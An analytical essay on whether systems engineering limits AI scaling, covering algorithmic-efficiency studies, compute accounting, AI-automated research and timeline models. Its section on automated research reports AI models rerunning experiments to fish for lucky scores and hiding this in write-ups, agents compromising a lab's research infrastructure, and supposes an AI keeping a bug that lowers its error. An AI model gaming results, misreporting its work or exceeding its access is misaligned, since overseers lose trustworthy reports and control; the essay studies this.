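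This is a real example of a bug fix that counts as algorithmic efficiency. The bug also resembles those that appear only at scale, because following Kaplan's advice did little harm to models of the size he had tested but more harm as developers used more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and correcting Kaplan's advice gave a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else they included gave a combined gain of about 2.6-fold, for a total of roughly 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared their logarithms, and the switch and the correction made up 88% of the total on that scale.

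If they are right, much of what Ho's group counted as algorithmic progress would not have happened without larger runs, which needed engineers as well as chips. Better algorithms and engineering are then complements, since a transformer's extra advantage at 10²² FLOP is of no use to a developer who can't keep a run of that size going. Neither study measures the contribution of engineering separately.

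The result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The LSTM runs stopped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating". When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured error fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

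LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Careful tuning could narrow the gap. But a comparison in FLOP leaves out a practical advantage of transformers. They can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits GPUs. LSTMs have to process them in order, so training them on the same cluster would probably leave more of the chips idle.

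Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this kind of omission, noting that FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of FLOP and that some changes with small efficiency gains make training much more stable. When they tried to train a transformer with plain gradient descent, they found it nearly impossible to scale with batches of more than 128 passages. An efficiency ratio can't describe such a case well, because it compares the compute two methods need to reach the same result, and one of them may never reach it.

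### Compute and "secret sauce"

The figure of 80% to 90% comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* examines the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. It estimates how much of each score came from compute, how much from progress shared by all developers at the time, and how much from the developer's own methods. It attributes the rest to the particular model.

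Compute accounted for most of the performance of frontier models. By their calculation, it contributed 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. Estimated training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the two models, while shared algorithmic progress over the same period was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

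Compute explained much less of the variation among ordinary models. Across all 809 models, it accounted for 32% of the differences in performance, while 47% remained specific to individual models. The most efficient large developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, got about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers did. After allowing for the developer and the release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

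These gaps look far too large to fit the view that any developer with enough money will also get the engineering. But a fair test of that view would compare developers with similar hardware, and the hardware here differed. The 61-fold figure that Mertens and colleagues report compares some of the world's richest companies with small organisations, and it relies on scores from questions that developers can prepare their models for.

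Data are a more likely explanation for much of the gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and researchers usually count only the small model's compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. He also says synthetic data greatly improved Microsoft's small Phi models. Mertens and colleagues include "engineering excellence" in their definition of secret sauce but can't separate it from good data.

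Their method cannot detect low utilisation either. A company whose GPUs average 11% of peak speed can look as efficient as one whose GPUs average 40%, because 6 × parameters × tokens counts only the calculations used to train the model. The regression coefficients imply that xAI used compute about 13 times as efficiently as small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. The xAI estimate is too uncertain to rule out no advantage, and even a precise estimate would not measure how well the company ran its clusters.

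GPT-4.5 is the clearest example of how this accounting treats engineering. Mertens and colleagues measured the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The total improvement was 2.5:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
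| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |

(The parts add up to slightly more than 2.5 because of rounding.) More compute seems to explain more than the entire improvement. But "more compute" also includes the success of OpenAI's engineers in keeping that troubled run going. If the model still performed worse than its size suggested, the shortfall is counted under "features of the particular model".

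The compute estimate is also doubtful. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside guess that works out to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly three times another outside estimate for the largest pre-training runs of 2026, a year after GPT-4.5. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the contribution of compute would fall by about 0.8, to 2.1, which is less than the total improvement, and the model-specific penalty would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these guesses and still found that compute was the main driver of progress at the frontier.

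The frontier changed soon after Mertens and colleagues' data end. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training. GPT-5 still scored much higher, 2.65 against 2.09, on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built by combining 38 benchmarks. Mertens and colleagues had left out reasoning models for lack of data on the compute these models use while answering. Their result describes a period when the best models were also the biggest, and it may not hold for later models.

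### Savings in FLOP and savings in time

Measuring FLOP and elapsed time separately is a better way to detect gains from systems engineering. If a run takes half as long but uses the same number of FLOP on the same chips, the improvement must have come from using the chips better. Gundlach made this comparison in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

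Every contestant uses eight H100 GPUs and must reach the same prediction error on the same collection of web text. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the training time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, and to 2 minutes and 20 seconds later that year. Contestants changed both the network and the code that runs it.

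Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP in each record-setting run. Reductions in FLOP explained nearly all the reductions in training time. Everything else, including better use of the chips and shorter number formats, made training only about 1.1 times as fast between 2024 and 2026.

That figure may be a little low. Byrnes points out that in 2024 one contestant gained 9% in speed by installing a newer version of PyTorch, which would account for nearly the whole 1.1-fold gain. In the competition for a larger model, the gap between time savings and FLOP savings was also wider. But even if Gundlach's estimate were off by half, the gains from systems work would be far smaller than those from using fewer FLOP.

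Engineers had already optimised the competition's original program with FlashAttention and fused operations, so contestants had little room to improve utilisation. To look further back, Gundlach compared the cost of training GPT-2's largest version in 2019, between $43,000 and $50,000, with the $672 that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent to match it in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a tenfold reduction, and Karpathy's run used about a third as many FLOP. Gundlach attributes the remaining reduction of about 2.25-fold to better use of the chips and other savings that don't reduce FLOP.

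Gundlach's hardware adjustment may be too large, because it uses the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. If Karpathy's run mostly used 16-bit numbers, the relevant peak is half as high, and the unexplained gain doubles to about 4.5-fold. Gundlach also says that the prices and the number of passes GPT-2 made through its training data could be wrong by a factor of four, so the true gain could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

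Karpathy has since cut the cost further. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73, which is about 600 times cheaper than seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this reduction might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from optimising the code. His figure for code is close to Gundlach's, but he offered the split as plausible and didn't measure it.

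Both results fit the ceiling on utilisation. Byrnes thinks that optimising a hasty first version of a program might make it 20 times as fast, and that another threefold speedup may be possible even months later. But he doesn't expect such gains to grow tenfold every two years. This is good evidence against treating systems engineering as an exponential trend comparable to the growth of compute.

The speedrun is much weaker evidence about how much a large cluster depends on engineers. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, calls the speedrun a small-scale version of pre-training. That description fits the learning problem, but using only eight GPUs avoids most of the systems problems. The GPUs fit in one server, so no data has to travel between racks or buildings. The model fits easily on a single GPU, so contestants don't have to divide its layers among several machines.

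Hardware failures hardly matter either. If each GPU and its connections failed once every five years on average, a three-minute run on eight GPUs would have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of being interrupted. A contestant whose run crashed could also restart it and lose only a few minutes, and the crash wouldn't appear in the list of records.

The rules also fix the number of GPUs, so the competition can't measure the work of keeping utilisation steady as a cluster grows. Gundlach describes much of the work on parallelism and memory as "enabling", because it mainly makes larger models possible rather than making existing ones cheaper.

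A more informative competition would repeat the same training job on 8, 512 and 8,192 GPUs, report the time lost to failures, and include the runs that never finished. It could start with a well-tuned program for eight GPUs and record how much labour each increase in the number of GPUs required. This would be expensive, but developers already collect most of these data when they prepare for a large run.

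### A counterfactual without the engineers

The models in these datasets all came from developers whose engineers had managed to finish the run, so the researchers could compare successful runs of different sizes but couldn't compare successful runs with failed ones. A finding that compute accounts for 88% of a model's performance therefore doesn't mean that a company could dismiss its engineers and keep 88% of the performance. Every run might need engineering even if the differences between finished runs came almost entirely from compute.

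The studies can help estimate how much smaller losses of compute would lower a model's score. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. If GPT-4.5 had been trained with half as much compute, its score would have fallen from about 85% to 81%. With only a tenth as much, as might happen if engineers couldn't get several clusters to work together, it would have been about 71%. These estimates assume that the regression measures the effect of compute correctly, and Whitfill's objection applies here too, since companies with more compute may also have better methods.

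To measure a larger change, researchers would have to vary the engineering while keeping the hardware fixed. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment of this sort, in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested programs that solve logic problems. They ran programs from 2019 on computers of the kind used in 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The new programs on old machines solved about as many problems as the old programs on new machines, so software had contributed about as much as hardware.

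The same experiment would be hard to interpret for AI training. Software from 2019 has no efficient code for today's chips and no way of keeping 100,000 of them running, so it might produce no usable model. A forecaster couldn't use that result to estimate the effect of a moderate shortage of engineering, because it would prove only that some engineering is necessary, which hardly anyone disputes.

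Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. To measure the effect of engineering, a company could give teams with different amounts of experience the same cluster, recipe and deadline, and compare how much useful computation each team put into its model. None of these studies varies the engineers, so their estimates can't show how much capability would be lost if engineering improved half as fast as the chip supply grew.

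## Whether engineering can be bought or automated as fast as compute grows

A forecaster can ignore engineering, even if every training run needs it, as long as laboratories can add it as fast as they add chips. They could hire more people, use software that others have published, or get AI systems to do the work. If engineering falls behind, each new cluster will produce less than a forecaster would expect from its size.

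### Hiring

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. From July to September 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Staff numbers have grown more slowly. Epoch AI's figures, which come from media reports, imply that Anthropic's workforce triples each year and OpenAI's grows 1.7-fold, though market research firms estimate that OpenAI's workforce is about twice as large.

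Compute spending per employee is therefore rising by about a third each year at Anthropic and by three quarters at OpenAI. Chips are also getting cheaper. If each dollar buys 49% more performance every year, computing power per employee doubles each year at Anthropic and grows 2.6-fold at OpenAI. These figures are rough, because the spending includes chips for running finished models and the workforce includes people who don't work on training. But hiring alone doesn't seem to be keeping up with compute.

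The supply of engineering may not need to grow as fast as compute. Code that divides a neural network among 10,000 GPUs can sometimes divide it among 100,000 with modest changes, and OpenAI designed its MRC network protocol so that very small teams could run several supercomputers. Engineers fall behind only if the number of chips per engineer grows faster than the work per chip shrinks.

Laboratories can afford to pay engineers more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. Epoch AI couldn't separate staff costs from other expenses, but they were at most the remaining $2.9 billion. Doubling everyone's pay would therefore have cost no more than increasing the compute budget by 43%. A budget growing fourfold a year would increase by that much in about three months.

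Higher pay mostly moves experienced people from one company to another. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such an offer might be worthwhile for Meta, but it doesn't increase the number of experienced people in the industry. People gain that experience only by working on large training runs, and few companies have run a job on 50,000 GPUs.

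Rapid hiring also dilutes experience. If a company triples its staff in a year, at least two thirds of its people have been there for less than a year. If it grows 1.7-fold, that minimum is about 41%. Some newcomers will have learned the work at other companies, but hiring between companies doesn't add experienced people to the industry as a whole.

People can learn quickly, though. Reflection's engineers raised goodput from 73% to 92% during a single 22-day run. If a company's rivals already run clusters of the size it wants well, it can probably hire some of their engineers and become competent within a year or two, although SpaceX's trouble with Colossus 1 shows that money doesn't guarantee this. The company with the largest cluster in the world has a harder problem, because nobody has experience running one that big.

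### Shared software and unpublished knowledge

Most developers don't write their training software from scratch. NVIDIA gives away Megatron-LM, which splits a transformer across many GPUs, and NCCL, which moves data between them. Microsoft's DeepSpeed shards the model's training state across GPUs. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released some of the communication and matrix-multiplication code from its training system.

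NVIDIA supplies much of the engineering needed to use its chips, and it profits from doing so because customers will buy more chips if they can use them well. This strengthens the view that engineering is part of scaling. Developers can also learn from Meta's and Reflection's technical reports how often GPUs fail and which remedies worked.

But free software still needs skilled users. When Reflection moved to new chips, it found a bug in FlashAttention-4. The bug that kept crashing the GPT-4.5 run was in PyTorch, which nearly everyone uses. Even NVIDIA's training jobs, many of them short experiments, average only 17% to 20% of peak speed, which suggests having the best libraries isn't enough to keep chips busy.

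The leading laboratories also keep a lot of information private. Researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists some of the redacted material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

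Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals would gain from the redacted information. Readers can't tell how much of it concerns systems engineering rather than data or algorithms, so the redactions are only weak evidence that knowledge of how to run clusters is scarce.

Published knowledge also arrives late, because somebody has to run a cluster of 100,000 GPUs before anyone can write a report on it. Sharing can therefore help others catch up with the leader, but it helps the leader much less, and the leader's largest run usually determines what forecasters expect at the frontier.

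### AI systems that write chip code

Automation could help the leader as well. An early example was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each new version, and builds on those that score best. *AI-Driven Research at Berkeley*, an overview of similar later work, credits AlphaEvolve with showing that such evolutionary methods can greatly improve computer systems' performance.

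Google applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve looked for better ways to cut the matrices into blocks, and timed each one on real TPUs. Each option was easy to check because changing the blocks affects the speed of the calculation but not its result. The routine became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made every routine 23% faster, training time would have fallen by less than a fifth. That saving would be valuable when a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but compute growth gives the same gain in only about six weeks at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year.

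In January 2026, TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training a model while the model works on a problem, improved a GPU routine used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Its version beat the best human one by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task examined the code and judged the result legitimate. They said the strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed.

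Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger gains on an easier task. Anthropic gives each new version of its AI model, Claude, code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

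A 52-fold speedup is possible only when the original code is very inefficient. A run that already gets 40% of its chips' peak speed can gain at most 2.5-fold from higher utilisation. Speedups this large matter more for the many small jobs that nobody tunes by hand, since researchers might ask an AI to spend an hour on them. If so, automation could raise the low average utilisation at companies like NVIDIA even if it did little for their best-tuned runs.

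There is little public evidence of a general speed-up so far. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note, finds a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and some acceleration in mathematics, but nothing dramatic in optimisation. However, the note covers only public discoveries, and a laboratory that finds a faster way to train models has good reason to keep it secret.

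### How much laboratory engineering AI already does

AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected AI to automate engineering sooner than idea generation. Figures from the laboratories suggest they were right.

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In an October securities filing, the company put Claude's share for September at over 90%.

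Writing code is only part of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is less reliable than a count of lines of code. But the ratings would have to be badly wrong for a rise this large to reflect no real change.

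Staff surveys are less convincing. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

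OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers more direct evidence on systems engineering. It estimates that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Staff reported that the agents were especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

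The agents still needed supervision. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents also created extra work for engineers. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Compute for reinforcement learning then fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions.

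Epoch AI looked for similar changes from outside, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each of 7,524 accepted code changes, then added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more work on 8% of their working days than the engineer was estimated to complete in 24 hours, compared with 2% a year earlier.

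The earlier figure is only two days out of 101, but the share was also only about 1% in each of the next two quarters, when there were many more days to count. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain because on a typical change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have written less code or built something simpler. Code for a training cluster may also be harder to automate than code for Codex, which is a product for programmers.

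METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% guess is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

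*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence so far that automated work adds to capability, though the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also covers everything Anthropic does to improve a model, so it doesn't show how much systems engineering contributes. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

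### Where automated research fell short

Epoch AI tested this kind of independent work directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better technique for post-training, the training that follows pre-training. It compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

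Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it also slowed down training, which a researcher who counted only training steps would have missed. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar elapsed time and excluded gains outside the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out. Somebody therefore had to check all the work by hand, which reduced the benefit of automating it.

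Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the SDPO paper's results, even though the paper was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that AI has trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both attempts. Among other failings, the agents had a poor sense of what resources they were using and couldn't abandon approaches that weren't working.

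These tests cover one invention and two papers, so they can't establish how often AI would fail. None of them involved a large cluster, since eight GPUs can provide 3,000 GPU-hours in about 16 days. But they are consistent with the laboratories' figures, because an AI can write most of a company's code while people decide what the code should do and whether the results are good. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but when Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees.

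### Quick checks and long runs

AI does best when it can check its own work quickly and easily. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* looks at software tasks of this kind that need no new ideas. It estimates that in March 2026, AI could complete about half of those that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. Those tasks were about 20 times as long as the ones AI could complete half the time in METR's standard set.

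The AI can write a set of tests and keep changing the program until it passes them all. It makes many mistakes, but the tests expose them. Redwood Research thinks that writing fast code for a precisely described experiment often works this way, because the AI can compare its version with a slow one known to be correct. This could also make it easier to use several kinds of chip, which was one of the difficulties at Colossus 1.

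Optimising a full-scale training run mostly doesn't fit the pattern, because checking a change can require an expensive experiment and some changes affect the model as well as the speed of training. For example, letting the chips get further out of step with one another may speed up training but produce a worse model, and engineers may not find out until they have trained a large model.

The difference in speed can be very large. An AI that needs one minute to test a new version of a routine on one GPU can try 1,440 versions a day. Now suppose a fault crashes a run on 50,000 GPUs at random, about once every 1,000 steps, and an engineer has a possible fix. If the fix does nothing, the run still has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of completing 3,000 steps without a crash. To keep the chance of a useless fix passing the test that low, the engineer has to run all 3,000 steps. At ten seconds a step,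 that takes more than eight hours, so the engineer can test fewer than three fixes a day.

More AI engineers could suggest more causes of a fault, but they would all have to test them on the same cluster. They would get further by finding a way to reproduce the fault on a few machines, or by spotting it in the code. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. An AI that can read code without tiring might find a bug in a rarely used part of PyTorch more easily than an engineer on call.

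AI can already fix some faults in large systems. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The problem was well suited to automation, though, because there were many failing jobs to examine and Claude could trigger the crash whenever it wanted.

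Silent errors are harder to handle, and a poor automatic check can make them worse. If a bug gives a network access to future tokens, its training error falls. An AI told to reduce that error might keep the bug, just as Sol and Fable 5 kept the results of lucky reruns.

### The bitter lesson applied to engineering

If AI learns to do this work, the history of engineering could resemble Sutton's history of chess. Engineers now tune code using their knowledge of particular chips and networks. AlphaEvolve instead uses a learned model to search through possible programs, and can try more of them with more compute. Sutton wrote in 2019 that he wanted AI agents that can "discover like we can", and an agent that discovers how to run a cluster would be a good example.

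If AI agents could replace engineers completely, the supply of engineering labour would depend mainly on chips and could grow faster than compute. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. OpenAI's staff grew more slowly, at about 1.7-fold a year. However, chips that run agents can't train a model at the same time.

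In that case, both views could be right about different periods. Engineering would have been a separate, scarce input while people had to do it, and would become part of scaling once AI could do it.

Critics reply that people still choose the targets and the tests. In an experiment by Prime Intellect, agents had to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. People supplied the starting program, which needed 3,290 steps, and the rules for what counted as a record. They also told the agents that a better method existed. An engineer facing a new cluster isn't told whether a better method exists, and may not know which measurement to improve.

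Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. Automation could therefore make experienced engineers even more valuable for a time.

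A case can still fit the bitter lesson when people choose the target, as they did when they gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and the goal of winning. For a forecaster, the amount of skilled time that choosing the target takes matters more, and AI is starting to take over some of that work as well. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) observes that developers increasingly use AI to write the tests and check the code.

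Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but the improvement over five months is still notable.

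Partial automation would let a laboratory keep up with growing engineering work for only a limited time. If AI did 80% of the engineering instantly and people did the rest at their present speed, the laboratory could do five times as much work. If the work needed doubled each year, as computing power per employee does at Anthropic, that gain would last a little over two years. The work may well grow more slowly, but for the laboratory to keep up indefinitely, AI would have to keep taking over more of the remaining 20%.

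The remaining work probably includes the tasks that are hardest to automate. OpenAI expects these tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and thinks compute may also become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear. When OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, very little of it was high-level planning.

Even complete automation might not remove every delay. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues in a July 2026 report that millions of automated researchers could still be limited by how well they divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Fred Brooks described the same difficulty with teams of human programmers. Automated engineers may coordinate better than people, but they would still have to wait for the first run on a new, larger cluster before they could learn from it.

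## What follows for timeline models based on compute

A timeline model is a set of equations for estimating when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing all of a laboratory's programming. Most of these models use compute as a main input, but none of those discussed below has a separate term for systems engineering. Engineers' work is included in the compute figure, software progress or research labour. A forecaster needs to know which, because a shortage of engineers would change the predicted date by a different amount in each case.

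### Effective compute in the older models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable to the human brain, and when a developer would have that much. She counted expected improvements in algorithms as extra compute, so her target was an amount of effective compute. Her median date for human-level AI was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

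Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE set their targets in the same way, but they also let AI speed up its own development. Both divide AI research into many tasks, and AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. An important parameter is how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate the first 20%. Suppose it takes 10,000 times more. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and increases 10,000-fold in about 3.4 years. Automation shortens this time because algorithms improve faster as AI does more of the research.

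Engineering contributes to both factors, and how much it contributes to each depends on how the forecaster counts compute. The split doesn't change the product, so these models work well enough as long as engineers keep progressing at their past rate. But they can't represent a year in which chips arrive before engineers are ready to use them.

So far, the older models seem to have predicted AI too late, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this omission had made them too optimistic. Davidson's original settings gave 2040, but compute and algorithms both improved faster than he expected, and his model now gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. This is some evidence that engineers have kept up with the chip supply until now, though it doesn't show that they can do so on much larger clusters.

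### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released a model that treats research labour in more detail. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, software progress depends mainly on coding labour, experiment compute and research taste. People and AI do the coding that turns ideas into experiments, and the compute is used to run them. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, so it determines how much a laboratory gains from each experiment.

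The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. The original version estimated its arrival date by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

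Most systems engineering belongs under coding labour, since an AI that replaced the coding staff would have to write the communication routines and repair crashed runs. Some of it is closer to research taste, as when OpenAI's engineers had to judge which possible cause of the GPT-4.5 crashes to investigate. However, the model projects training compute separately. It allows for a laboratory having too few coders to use its experiment compute well, but not for one that buys 100,000 chips and can't make them work together.

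In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading model's training run, because a laboratory must train a new model before it benefits from better software. This change made very fast progress less likely in the simulation. The group also said it was becoming harder to defend treating training compute as a single number that determines capability.

The same update added another way to date the Automated Coder, using the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that speed-up at twofold and assumed that its excess over 1 would double every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. This simple version does not include compute. The full model allows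 for changes in compute growth, and its estimates from coding speed-ups, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over about three months, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August dates were slightly earlier still.

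A much larger change followed in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is about 1.74). They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if laboratories don't deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

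Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. When they matched the November speed-up alone, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

The current medians thus rely heavily on one partly redacted study. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1- to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. At the bottom of that range, AI would have made progress only about 1.08 times as fast (1.1^0.8).

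The original method had problems too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for relying heavily on time horizons. One parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR made its own forecast of about 2032 in February, before its study of Anthropic.

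Cotra's view has also changed a great deal since 2020. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

### Halving the growth of compute

One way to find out how much a forecast depends on compute is to slow the growth of compute and recalculate the date. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute for research and development also grew at a steady exponential rate over that period. Their model has two equations:

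time horizon = F(A × C)

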